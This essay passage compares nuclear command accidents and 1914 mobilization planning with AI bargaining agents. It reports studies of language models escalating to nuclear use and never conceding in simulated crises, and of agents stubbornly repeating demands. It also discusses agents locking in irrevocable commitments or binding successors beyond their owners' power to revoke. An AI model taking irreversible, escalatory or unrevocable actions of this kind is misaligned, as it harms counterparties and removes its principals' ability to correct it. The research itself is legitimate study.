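In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested high-reliability theory against Perrow's normal accident theory. He chose American nuclear command because it should have been a favorable case for high-reliability theory. The stakes were very high, money was plentiful, and Strategic Air Command was famous for discipline. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation of an American weapon, and no false alarm had started a war. If this record hid serious safety problems, they would support Perrow's theory more strongly than similar problems at a badly run chemical plant.

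Sagan could not count accidental nuclear wars, because there had been none. If the chance of one were 1 percent a year, the world would still get through forty years without one about two times in three. At 5 percent a year, it would do so about one time in eight. The absence of such a war is therefore evidence against the higher figure but does very little to rule out the lower one. Sagan looked instead for close calls in declassified records and interviews, beginning with the Cuban missile crisis, when the whole force went on alert and parts of it that normally had little contact began to interact.

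One such contact occurred at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where SAC took over the test silos during the crisis and put nuclear warheads on nine missiles, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists*. Another missile, an Atlas, was already waiting for a test flight. The crew launched it at four in the morning on 26 October, without further orders from Washington, according to a passage from Sagan's book reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Kennedy's advisers were watching the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba and did not know that an American missile was flying over the Pacific.

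Everybody at Vandenberg seems to have done his job. One group armed missiles because of the crisis, while another launched a test missile on schedule because nobody had thought to stop it. The test would have been harmless in September, but it was potentially provocative in October because missiles were being armed in the next silo. This is a clear example of the unplanned interactions that Perrow described. The danger was probably smaller than it sounds, since the Soviet Union had no warning satellites in 1962 and may not have seen the launch.

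A safeguard triggered a second incident that week. Around midnight on 25 October, a sentry at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly and rang the bell ordering interceptors to take off. The pilots had been told to expect no drills, so they believed war had begun. They were starting down the runway in aircraft armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles when an officer drove out and signalled them to stop.

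### The bomber that watched the radar

In Sagan's most troubling case, a bomber serving as a backup for a warning radar could have destroyed the radar. In the 1960s the United States had a large radar at Thule, in northwest Greenland, to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. If the radar went silent, commanders in America would need to know whether a Soviet strike had destroyed it or a cable had failed. SAC therefore kept a B-52 circling nearby so its crew could look.

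According to MiGFlug's *Thule 1968*, McNamara tried to end the airborne patrols in 1966, and a compromise left four bombers in the air each day. SAC assigned one of them to Thule without telling the civilian authorities, because it had decided they did not need to know. MiGFlug is a commercial aviation site, but its account agrees with Sagan's.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of the B-52 on this patrol. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material but did not start a nuclear chain reaction.

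If the aircraft had crashed into the radar, the radar would have stopped transmitting, and the bomber crew would no longer have been there to explain why. Officers in the United States would have seen what they expected to see after a Soviet attack. If the crash had also caused a nuclear explosion, which was unlikely, the mistake would have been almost impossible to detect in time. The B-52 was a sensible safeguard against a broken cable, but the planners had treated the radar and the bomber as independent even though the bomber could crash into the radar. Sagan found no sign that they had considered this possibility.

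### Why learning failed

High-reliability theory allows for mistakes as long as an organization learns from them, and American commanders learned some things. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports that the rising moon looked like a missile attack in the early days of long-range radar, and that false alarms are more likely with any new system. This suggests that operators got better at recognizing false alarms.

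But staff repeated some mistakes, such as letting rehearsals run on equipment that also gave real warnings. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile attack from Cuba on Florida when a satellite appeared over the horizon. They confused the two and reported a real missile. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the main American warning centre, and officers there saw a massive Soviet attack on their screens.

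Sagan blames much of this on organizational politics. A base commander who reports a near miss invites an investigation of his own base. SAC's leaders wanted Congress and the president to trust them with more weapons, so they had reason to present each crisis as a success. Secrecy meant that people who might have learned from a near miss never heard about it. After the Thule crash, inquiries dealt with the fire and the contamination, and the United States ended its airborne nuclear patrols within a day. That stopped the bomber flights over the radar, but officials were acting on concerns about the public outcry and about Denmark, which governed Greenland and did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, rather than about the danger to the warning system.

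Perrow's theory is mainly about the structure of technical systems, so this finding does not follow directly from it. A perfectly honest organization might still have had the accident at Thule, but would have been more likely to discuss what the accident could have caused. Sagan's evidence about learning therefore supports the organizational interest theory at least as much as normal accident theory.

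### The reply from Berkeley

La Porte answered Sagan in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He said the Berkeley group had never claimed that redundancy and training would guarantee safety. They had observed a few unusual organizations and described how these did so well, at considerable cost and with constant effort. He thought the two bodies of work complemented each other, and that Sagan had created a contest between them by turning the group's observations into a theory of accident prevention.

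He had a point, since describing a carrier that has few accidents is different from predicting that any organization with the same habits will have few. But the defence also makes high-reliability research less useful for deciding whether to build a dangerous system. If the researchers can't say how much good management improves safety, nobody can rely on it to make nuclear alerts safe.

A supporter of high-reliability theory can also count Sagan's incidents as successes for redundancy. Somebody stopped the interceptors at Volk Field, and the radar report from New Jersey did not lead to an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that several things would have to go wrong to cause an accidental launch or explosion, and that in most past incidents only one or two did. Sagan was also searching for failures in an organization with thousands of weapons, and he would have found some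 in almost any organization. His cases are hard to convert into a failure rate without knowing how many alarms, flights and tests went smoothly.

The incidents show that safeguards shared weaknesses their designers had missed, as at Thule. These shared weaknesses matter more than the number of incidents, because estimates of the probability of accidental war multiplied the failure rates of safeguards that were assumed to be independent.

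Dulac, Marais and Leveson, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both sides. They think Perrow is too pessimistic, because designers can often reduce complexity and coupling instead of accepting them. They also argue that the Berkeley researchers confuse reliability with safety. The Vandenberg launch illustrates the difference. The Atlas took off on schedule, so the system was reliable in the narrow sense, but delaying the launch would have been safer.

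### Nuclear alerts and the mobilizations of 1914

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, feared that American and Soviet alerts could escalate in response to each other, as the mobilizations of July 1914 had done. Each side monitored the other's forces with sensors, and its own forces responded to what the sensors detected. The Council for a Livable World quotes his warning that the two sides were so tightly coupled that a small disturbance anywhere could grow as it spread through the whole system.

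An incident during the Suez crisis in November 1956 shows what he meant. American headquarters received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and Soviet warships leaving the Black Sea. Together these looked like the start of a Soviet intervention. In fact, the aircraft over Turkey were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president home, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the ships were on an exercise. If forces on both sides had been on higher alert, they might have reacted to the combined reports before anyone had checked each one.

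The comparison with 1914 works well for the war plans themselves. In both periods, military staffs had decided years earlier how fast a war would start and how large the first attack would be, and leaders learned the details late. Lemnitzer's warning about partial execution resembles what Yanushkevich told Sazonov about partial mobilization. A minister or president who wanted to send a limited signal found that the available forces were designed for a much larger operation.

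The comparison with 1914 works less well for nuclear alerts. Reservists who mobilized in 1914 left their farms and factories, filled the railways and could not wait at the frontier for months. In October 1962 SAC went to its highest alert up to that time, stayed there for about four weeks and then stood down. Bombers could also fly towards the Soviet Union and turn back unless they received a further order to attack. Missiles could not be recalled after launch, but keeping them ready did not commit anyone to firing them. German mobilization included an attack on Liège, and no nuclear alert included anything comparable.

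Leaders also had very different expectations. Officers in 1914 thought that a few days' lead might bring them territory or save an ally, and many expected to win. By 1961 American planners told the president that some Soviet weapons would get through even if the United States struck first. That made moving first much less attractive, though a commander who thought war was certain could still hope to reduce the damage. The Soviet leadership did little publicly to match the American alert in 1962, so the upward spiral that Bracken described was never fully tested.

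Railways and nuclear command also differed in how they could go wrong. A mobilization was tightly coupled but not especially complex in Perrow's sense. Conrad's railway officers knew what would happen if they tried to turn B-Group round, and said so, whereas nobody at Vandenberg, Volk Field or Thule had worked out the connection that mattered until after the event. The nuclear system was also much faster, since the alert force was meant to launch on about fifteen minutes' warning. A telegram the next morning might still have stopped a bad order in July 1914, but an American president acting on a false warning would have had to discover the error before his missiles left the ground.

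## Whether training could make an AI's bargaining policy rigid

An AI agent's bargaining policy is the rule it uses to decide what to demand, what to accept and what to do if there is no agreement. Like a war plan, the policy takes shape before the dispute begins. The developer produces most of it through training and, unlike a general staff, which writes its plan down, may never see it set out as a rule. The agent might apply the policy to negotiations over a delivery date, a lawsuit, or the division of computing power between two governments' AI projects.

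A rigid policy can be tough or yielding. An agent that asks for 70 percent of something, learns that the other side cannot give up that much, and settles for 45 percent is tough but flexible. An agent that accepts every first offer is rigid, because it keeps accepting even when the offers become absurd. Two stubborn agents can end up in a conflict that neither wanted, and a yielding agent may encourage others to push harder.

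### Locking in a demand too early

DiGiovanni (2026) works at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. His paper *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who want the same resource. In the bargaining phase, each agent tells the other what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If they have locked in incompatible demands, each does what it said it would do.

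Before that, the agents go through a preparation phase. Each can commit to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. It can also open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments, or spend the time thinking and developing better ways to commit. The phase ends when each knows the one procedure the other has committed to, and by then there may be very little left to negotiate.

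In an example from CLR, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120 percent, so the systems do whatever they planned to do without a deal.

Whether a system should lock in depends on how likely it thinks the other is to do the same. Suppose that they split the resource evenly if neither locks in, that a system which locks in alone gets 60 and leaves the other 40, and that a conflict leaves both with nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other system locks in, then locking in yields 60(1 − *q*) on average, and holding back yields 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q*. Locking in yields more only when *q* is below 20 percent. If each system estimates *q* at 10 percent, both lock in and conflict is certain.

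Game theorists often rule out such mistakes by assuming that players have correct expectations about each other. DiGiovanni drops that assumption and considers doing so one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining. Dropping it seems reasonable for AI systems that different companies have trained in secret and that may meet only once.

CLR points out that conditional commitments, such as demanding 60 percent unless the other side has already made an incompatible commitment, may not solve the problem. An agent that promises to back down invites the other to demand more, so it may prefer an unconditional demand. Some conditional commitments can also still lead to conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree, so they fight if Bob has already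 committed to 60 percent. Conrad's plan for B-Group was also conditional, but only until he chose where to send it.

DiGiovanni's model covers only two agents, assumes their commitments are fully credible, and leaves out what their developers choose to train. It shows how rigid policies could do harm, but not whether training would produce them. The military planners prepared for one expected war, left their responses to other wars undeveloped, and tested their plans in exercises that shared the plans' assumptions. These three habits have fairly close counterparts in AI training.

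### Training against one expected opponent

Developers can train a negotiator by imitation, adjusting it until it predicts what people said in real negotiations. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiates, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. This requires a practice partner, which in self-play is a copy of the agent or an earlier version of it. The agent learns what works against that partner, much as Schlieffen's staff learned to plan for one kind of war.

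An early experiment at Facebook shows how training can affect an AI's bargaining (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017, *Deal or No Deal?*). The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations in which two paid participants had to agree on how to divide a few books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each person, but the two valued the individual items differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

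The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using 4,086 simulated conversations with a fixed copy of the imitator, and with planning. To plan each message, the agent generated ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. They tested every version on new problems, both with the imitator and with people who believed they were talking to another person.

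| Agent | Deals with the imitator | Deals with people | Agent's average score with people | People's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| With planning | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| With both | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Against the imitator, the agent with both improvements reached more deals than any other version and averaged 8.3 points, compared with 5.4 for imitation alone. With people, it failed to reach a deal more than two times in five. Its deals were good, averaging 8.0 points, but it missed so many that its overall score was slightly below the plain imitator's. It outscored its human partners mainly because they did much worse than they had with the plain imitator.

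Lewis and colleagues found that the improved agents tended to rephrase the same demand on every turn. The imitator eventually gave in, but people often preferred getting nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent, a preference the imitator had not captured. The researchers had unintentionally encouraged stubbornness by rewarding points and supplying a partner that hardly ever punished it.

Unlike Schlieffen's staff, the Facebook team had no institution to defend. It kept its practice partner fixed because the agents drifted away from normal English when both learned at once, and it discovered the resulting problem within the same study. A developer today could add stubborn, proud or vindictive practice partners with modest effort, whereas the German staff had no comparable way to vary its opponent in the summer manoeuvres.

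### When agents have different ideas of a fair deal

An AI agent may lack a response that its training never required, much as the German staff lacked an eastern timetable in 1914. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) looks at this problem in agents that different developers train separately and then deploy against each other.

In their simplest game, two people want to attend a concert together. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky is more equal and gives the worse-off person more. Choosing between the concerts by coin toss would give them 3 and 1.5 points on average, which maximizes the product of their average scores, another reasonable standard of fairness. Two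 sensible developers could therefore easily train their agents to expect different outcomes.

The researchers compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did somewhat worse than agents that had trained together, even when they had the same standard of fairness as each other, and much worse when their standards differed.

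One of the training methods gave the agents no standard of fairness. Agents from separate training runs still settled on different outcomes in the concert game, so two developers using the same method could end up with incompatible agents by chance.

The other method produced agents that cooperated until they detected cheating and then punished the cheat. They had no response for a partner that was honestly following a different standard. In the concert game, they did not treat the partner's choice as cheating, but they could not adjust to it. In a more complicated game, where two agents move around a grid collecting coins, they sometimes misclassified such a partner as a cheat and punished it. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, pairs that both aimed for the highest total averaged 0.82. In one arrangement, pairing such an agent with one that aimed to limit inequality lowered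 the score to 0.12.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable standards and let them try another when a partner seemed to be following a different one. This helped a great deal. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common, and one flexible agent was often enough for the pair to coordinate.

But an agent that will accept either of two standards ends up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only one. The paper shows that this trade-off is fundamental. Suppose the first player insists on Bach and the second on Stravinsky, and each plays a strategy that would be its best reply to a partner who agreed. The first can't average more than 2, because that is the most anyone can get from a partner committed to Stravinsky. By the same reasoning, the second can't average more than 1. An agent can do better across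 many partners only by adopting a policy that some of them could exploit. A developer may therefore have a reason to leave flexibility out, just as a general staff might choose not to prepare an alternative plan that a minister could order it to use.

These agents were tiny by current standards, had exact information about each other's payoffs, and could not exchange messages. A language model can propose a coin toss in one sentence, and its training data covers many standards of fairness, so it is unlikely to have only two responses available. A railway section needed months to write a new timetable, while a language model can draft a new offer in seconds. The missing-timetable problem is therefore probably less serious for language models than for small agents trained on a single game. A model may still have learned never to use some of the responses it could write.

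### Passing a test made from the plan's own assumptions

The German staff seems to have rigged its 1912 war game, but AI developers can end up with a misleading test without rigging it. Stastny and colleagues chose their training settings by how well agents did with partners they had trained alongside, which was a reasonable way to find competent agents. But a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the agents cooperated well, and would have discovered the problem only after they began dealing with another company's agent.

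The Facebook agents that planned ahead still had this problem when they negotiated with people. Each time they chose a message, they predicted the person's reply using a model of the same compliant imitator. This was in effect a war game in which their own side played the enemy. If a person refused three times, the agent read those refusals as part of the conversation, but the model it used to predict the next reply stayed the same.

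The German staff stood to lose standing if its war games came out badly, while a training program has no stake in its results, although the people who run it may. Developers can also repeat a test thousands of times with new partners, which war planners could not do. Like the staffs of 1914, however, developers may have to guess how their most important opponent will act, because it may be a rival's unreleased system.

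### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three much more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a game that none of them had trained for specifically. In each game, the models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

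Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They announced one action and could secretly take another. Before choosing, each model had to assess the situation in writing and predict what its opponent would do. Twelve games had a deadline, and nine could run for up to forty turns.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

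Payne suggests two explanations, neither of which he tested. Training may let models learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may assume that any concession would ruin their reputation. The design of the game is a third possible explanation. In some scenarios, the models were told that they could lose their other allies or their regime if they backed down, and the briefings described one of the leaders as unpredictable. A human player with the same instructions might also have avoided concessions. A better test of training would put the same models in scenarios where a small concession would clearly bring a good settlement, and see whether they still refused.

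The deadline results make it hard to call the models rigid in general. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but it won six of eight when there was a deadline. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne warns that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so he could not completely separate the effects of the two. There were also very few games. Still, an evaluator who had run only the games without deadlines would have judged this model safely passive.

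GPT-5.2's opponents made much the same mistake. In one game, Claude had a large lead on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real attack, but still forecast restraint. The models had plenty of evidence about how GPT-5.2 behaved early in a game but none about its behavior at the end.

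### What the critics of the crisis study object to

The study attracted alarming headlines, partly because of its 95 percent figure. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to nuclear threats. In Payne's paper, it is the share of games in which both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons, for example by putting forces on alert. The models used nuclear weapons less often, though still frequently. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

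The most specific criticism comes from *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which points out that the accidents Payne built into the game only made actions more aggressive. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of jumping one to three steps up the ladder, and this happened 46 times. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such jumps, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. The post also criticizes the game for rewarding aggression.

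The objection about accidents is a good reason to distrust the counts of nuclear wars, but it does not explain the lack of concessions, because the rule changed only actions that were already at the nuclear level. The objection about rewards is a stronger challenge to the evidence on concessions, since a model that learns during a game that aggression wins has little reason to concede.

Others doubt that the study matters for real nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), by Peter W. Singer, argues that no political leader would hand such a decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that such systems already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* finds that the abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation and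 favors more concrete ones, such as a crisis over Taiwan in 2030. These objections are fair for nuclear weapons but matter less for bargaining in general, because companies may well let agents negotiate contracts long before any government gives one control over nuclear weapons.

### Models that give in too easily

Some of the same experiments found agents that yielded too much. The Facebook imitator scored 4.7 points against people, who scored 5.8, and Lewis and colleagues describe such models as overly willing to compromise. This may be partly because language models favor likely wording. There are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to counter it, so any single counter-offer is unlikely even when people make counter-offers most of the time.

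Suppose people accept an offer 40 percent of the time, always with the same word, and otherwise choose evenly among a hundred counter-offers, so that each counter-offer has a probability of 0.6 percent. Developers often sharpen a model's choices towards the likeliest ones, and the Facebook team used a setting that roughly squares each probability and rescales the results. If each message were a single choice, an agent imitating these people would accept about 98 percent of the time with that setting. Real models choose word by word, so the effect would be smaller, but an agent could still become much more yielding than the people it imitates.

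GPT-5.2's open-ended games are a more recent example. It had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, but they learned that they could escalate without much risk. It identified the problem in its written assessments but carried on in the same way. This looks more like rigidity than its behaviour under a deadline does, although the rigid policy was restraint. According to Payne, an earlier study he wrote with Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models were highly cooperative in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with catastrophic results against hostile opponents.

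However, in a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Training evidently does not push every model in the same direction. A model's behavior seems to depend on what it imitates, what it is rewarded for, and how the scenario describes the stakes.

### Retraining a policy and undoing a commitment

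A trained disposition would be a serious source of rigidity if developers could not remove it. In the Facebook experiment, the model's compliance seems to have been easy to change. About four thousand simulated conversations made it a tougher negotiator, even though the researchers kept mixing in some of the original training to preserve its English. The network was small and the task narrow, so a large model's dispositions could be more persistent.

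Payne sees striking parallels between how models behaved in his crisis games and how earlier models from the same companies behaved in the prisoner's dilemma study, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions. But a company may train each new model in a similar way, which would produce similar behaviour even if no disposition survived retraining. GPT-5.2's reversal under a deadline also shows that a change of circumstances can alter behaviour without retraining.

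None of these experiments tests lock-in directly. A direct test might train an agent to bargain hard, change the situation so that bargaining hard no longer works, and measure how much more training it takes to change the policy. The test should also let the agent bind itself or a successor before it knows what the other side has done. The Facebook agents could refuse a deal, and Payne's models could threaten, but neither could make a promise that their owners couldn't revoke.

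That difference matters because a developer can retrain an agent between disputes. But if the agent has already bound a successor to demand 60 percent, retraining the original won't change the successor's demand. The armies of 1914 similarly struggled to change their plans once the trains had left. CLR plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out better ways of bargaining. It expects that clear failures may appear in only a small share of high-stakes cases, and it does not know how well the results would apply to future systems.

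## Whether developers' incentives would favour rigid bargaining policies

DiGiovanni's model of two AI agents in a dispute leaves out their developers' choices, such as whether to train an AI to cooperate. A company that expects its agent to negotiate with a rival's has good reason to care how stubborn its own agent is. The company may do better with an agent more stubborn than the company would be.

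### Sending an agent who cannot give way

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, so he has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the final offer. The buyer then makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

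A buyer can also commit to a maximum price by sending an agent with limited authority. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorizes the agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent's lack of authority helps the buyer as long as the seller knows about it and has not already bound himself to demand $19,000. It helps much less if the seller can reach the board. Similarly, if the buyer had bet a third party that he would not pay more than $16,000, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release him. An AI agent's refusal to concede would also be of little use if a rival could call the owner and ask him to overrule it.

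Economists call this strategic delegation. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) modelled two competing firms that both use it. Each owner chooses how much to reward his manager for profit and how much for sales, and the managers then compete, knowing each other's contracts. When the firms compete over how much to produce, each owner rewards sales. A manager with this contract produces a lot, and the rival manager cuts back to keep the price from falling too far.

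For example, demand and costs might be such that two ordinary profit-seeking managers would earn their firms 100 each. If only one owner rewards sales, and gives sales the weight that most benefits him, his firm earns 112.5 and the other earns about 56. If both owners reward sales this way, each firm earns 72, so both would prefer that neither did.

The result reverses when the firms sell similar products and compete on price. A manager who raises his price encourages his rival to do the same, so both owners discourage their managers from pursuing sales, and both earn more. Whether an owner wants an aggressive agent therefore depends on whether the opponent will retreat or retaliate. The imitator that Facebook used as a practice partner retreated, but many people would rather lose the deal than give in.

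Fershtman and Judd also find that owners distort their managers' incentives less when they are unsure of future costs, and hardly at all when there are many competitors. An owner facing uncertainty wants a manager who can respond to events rather than one ordered to produce a fixed output. A developer whose agent will enter thousands of unfamiliar disputes should likewise want it to adapt. Strategic delegation gives the developer a reason to make the agent tough, but it favours rigidity only if a fixed demand is the most convincing way to show toughness.

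Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply the theory to AI. A firm hiring a negotiator must choose among existing people, whereas a developer can in principle choose its agent's preferences quite freely. They suggest modelling this as a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain, and they warn of a possible race to the bottom that destroys much of what the agents are bargaining over. But they stress that developers cannot be sure what a trained agent is trying to achieve. A developer that wants a moderately tough agent might therefore get one that is impossible to bargain with.

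### How often two tough agents would meet

Suppose two developers each train an agent to be either tough or flexible, and the agents then divide something worth 100. The figures are invented, and each entry shows what the first developer gets.

| First developer's agent | Rival's agent is flexible | Rival's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Tough | 60 | 0 |

A developer does better with a flexible agent if it knows its rival's agent is tough, because 40 is better than nothing, and with a tough agent if it knows its rival's is flexible. One tough agent and one flexible agent would therefore be a stable pair, but each developer would want the tough one.

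Now suppose neither can see what the other is training. Let *p* be the probability that each chooses tough. In a mixed equilibrium, each developer expects the same average from either choice, so

60(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*.

This gives *p* = 1/5. Both developers choose tough 4 percent of the time, which results in conflict. Each developer averages 48 overall.

The developer may not bear the whole cost of a conflict. Its customer loses the contract and pays the lawyers, and in a dispute between governments the public could suffer most. If the developer counts a conflict as *k* instead of 0, the probability becomes

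*p* = 10 ÷ (50 − *k*).

When *k* is 20, each developer chooses a tough agent one time in three, and conflict occurs about 11 percent of the time. When *k* is above 40, a tough agent is better whatever the rival does, so both developers choose tough agents and every negotiation ends in conflict.

These percentages assume that each developer correctly estimates how likely the other is to choose tough, an assumption that DiGiovanni thinks a theory of AI bargaining should drop. Toughness becomes more attractive the less a developer loses from a conflict, and this pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

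The calculation also leaves out a reason for restraint. If a few companies supply most of the agents, a company's agent will often negotiate with a copy of itself. Suppose that a fraction *s* of its negotiations are with copies, that it cannot recognize them, and that every other company's agent is flexible. A tough agent then averages 60(1 − *s*), while a flexible one averages 50. The tough agent does better only if *s* is below one sixth. A developer with a large market share would have to consider the damage tough agents do to each other, because its own customers would be on both sides of many negotiations.

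### What customers would notice

Unlike a general staff, an AI developer has customers, and most people who hire a negotiator want a deal. Customers who see too many negotiations collapse may switch to another company, so the developer would bear more of the losses from those failures.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence on what customers want and notice. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, without consulting them after trading began. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

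Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. These employees were no more likely to sell their items, and they did not pay less for what they bought. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Customers who learn that aggressive instructions barely help have little reason to want an aggressive agent.

However, customers may not learn this. In parallel markets, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a sizeable difference when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. If customers cannot tell that they got a worse price, they probably cannot tell that a slightly softer opening offer would have saved a lost sale. The traders were also colleagues exchanging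 ping-pong balls and old bicycles, so we can learn little from the experiment about disputes in which one side has a lot to lose.

Companies that buy from many suppliers may check more carefully. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) proposes judging agents by whether they advance their owner's economic interests, and counts value lost through delay against the agent. A buyer using this standard would penalize needless stubbornness. The paper also points out that automation lets firms negotiate with suppliers they could never have dealt with individually, so a systematic mistake would affect all of those contracts.

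People may also choose fairer policies when they set them in advance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. It attributes this partly to the agent's inability to change course during the game, which kept anger at the other side's behaviour from affecting the result. Rigidity made these agents better partners because their owners had chosen reasonable terms while calm.

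### What the other side can see

According to Schelling, a commitment needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Germany's plan to seize Liège, for example, took away its freedom to mobilize and wait, but because Germany kept the plan secret, Russia had no added reason to be cautious.

Secrecy should therefore weaken a developer's reason to train a tough agent. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract that outsiders cannot observe does not work as a commitment if everyone knows that an ordinary contract would solve the problems between owner and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, it sometimes does.

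A commercial model's policy is unlikely to stay secret for long. Fershtman and Judd expect managers who compete repeatedly to learn one another's incentives, and a rival company could run thousands of practice negotiations against a publicly available model. An unreleased government system would be much harder to study, so its developer would gain less from making it tough. But if it turned out tough anyway, its opponents would have no warning.

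Wide use creates another incentive for rigidity. Schelling notes that a union dealing with many employers can refuse one employer a concession by pointing to all the others who would then demand it. A model that negotiates for thousands of customers is in a similar position, since a trick that wins a concession from it once may work everywhere. Its developer would have good reason to make it hold firm over small sums, even where a human negotiator would split the difference.

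### Racing to commit first

In the illustration, a developer that could show the world its tough agent first would get 60, and a sensible rival would settle for 40, so developers would be tempted to commit early. Schelling saw the danger of this in negotiations by letter. If a demand becomes binding when the writer signs it, two letters can cross in the post and commit both sides to terms that neither can accept. Someone who plainly cannot receive letters has an advantage, because no rival's demand can reach him in time to stop him from making his own.

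DiGiovanni describes the same tactic in AI agents. While an agent is still working out a sophisticated policy, its rival might lock in a high demand to influence that policy. The agent might therefore block itself from learning of the demand, so that the rival gains nothing by locking it in early. The rival can do this too, and then neither knows what the other has decided.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that look only at the expected consequences of their choices and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats because they expect resisting to be worse, and they threaten others whenever they expect it to work. The first to commit can therefore largely control what the second does.

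By "first" Kokotajlo means before studying the opponent, not earlier by the clock. An agent that studies its opponent carefully before deciding may discover a commitment it then feels obliged to accommodate. It would have done better to commit before looking, which gives agents a reason to decide while they still know very little. He adds that AI systems may be able to bind themselves far more easily than people can, by changing their own code. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

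In July 1914, leaders rushed to carry out plans that their staffs had spent years preparing. In a commitment race, agents would instead rush the planning itself, deciding what to demand before thinking it through. Competition between AI companies to release products may leave less time for testing, but it gives no company a reason to bind its agent to a particular demand.

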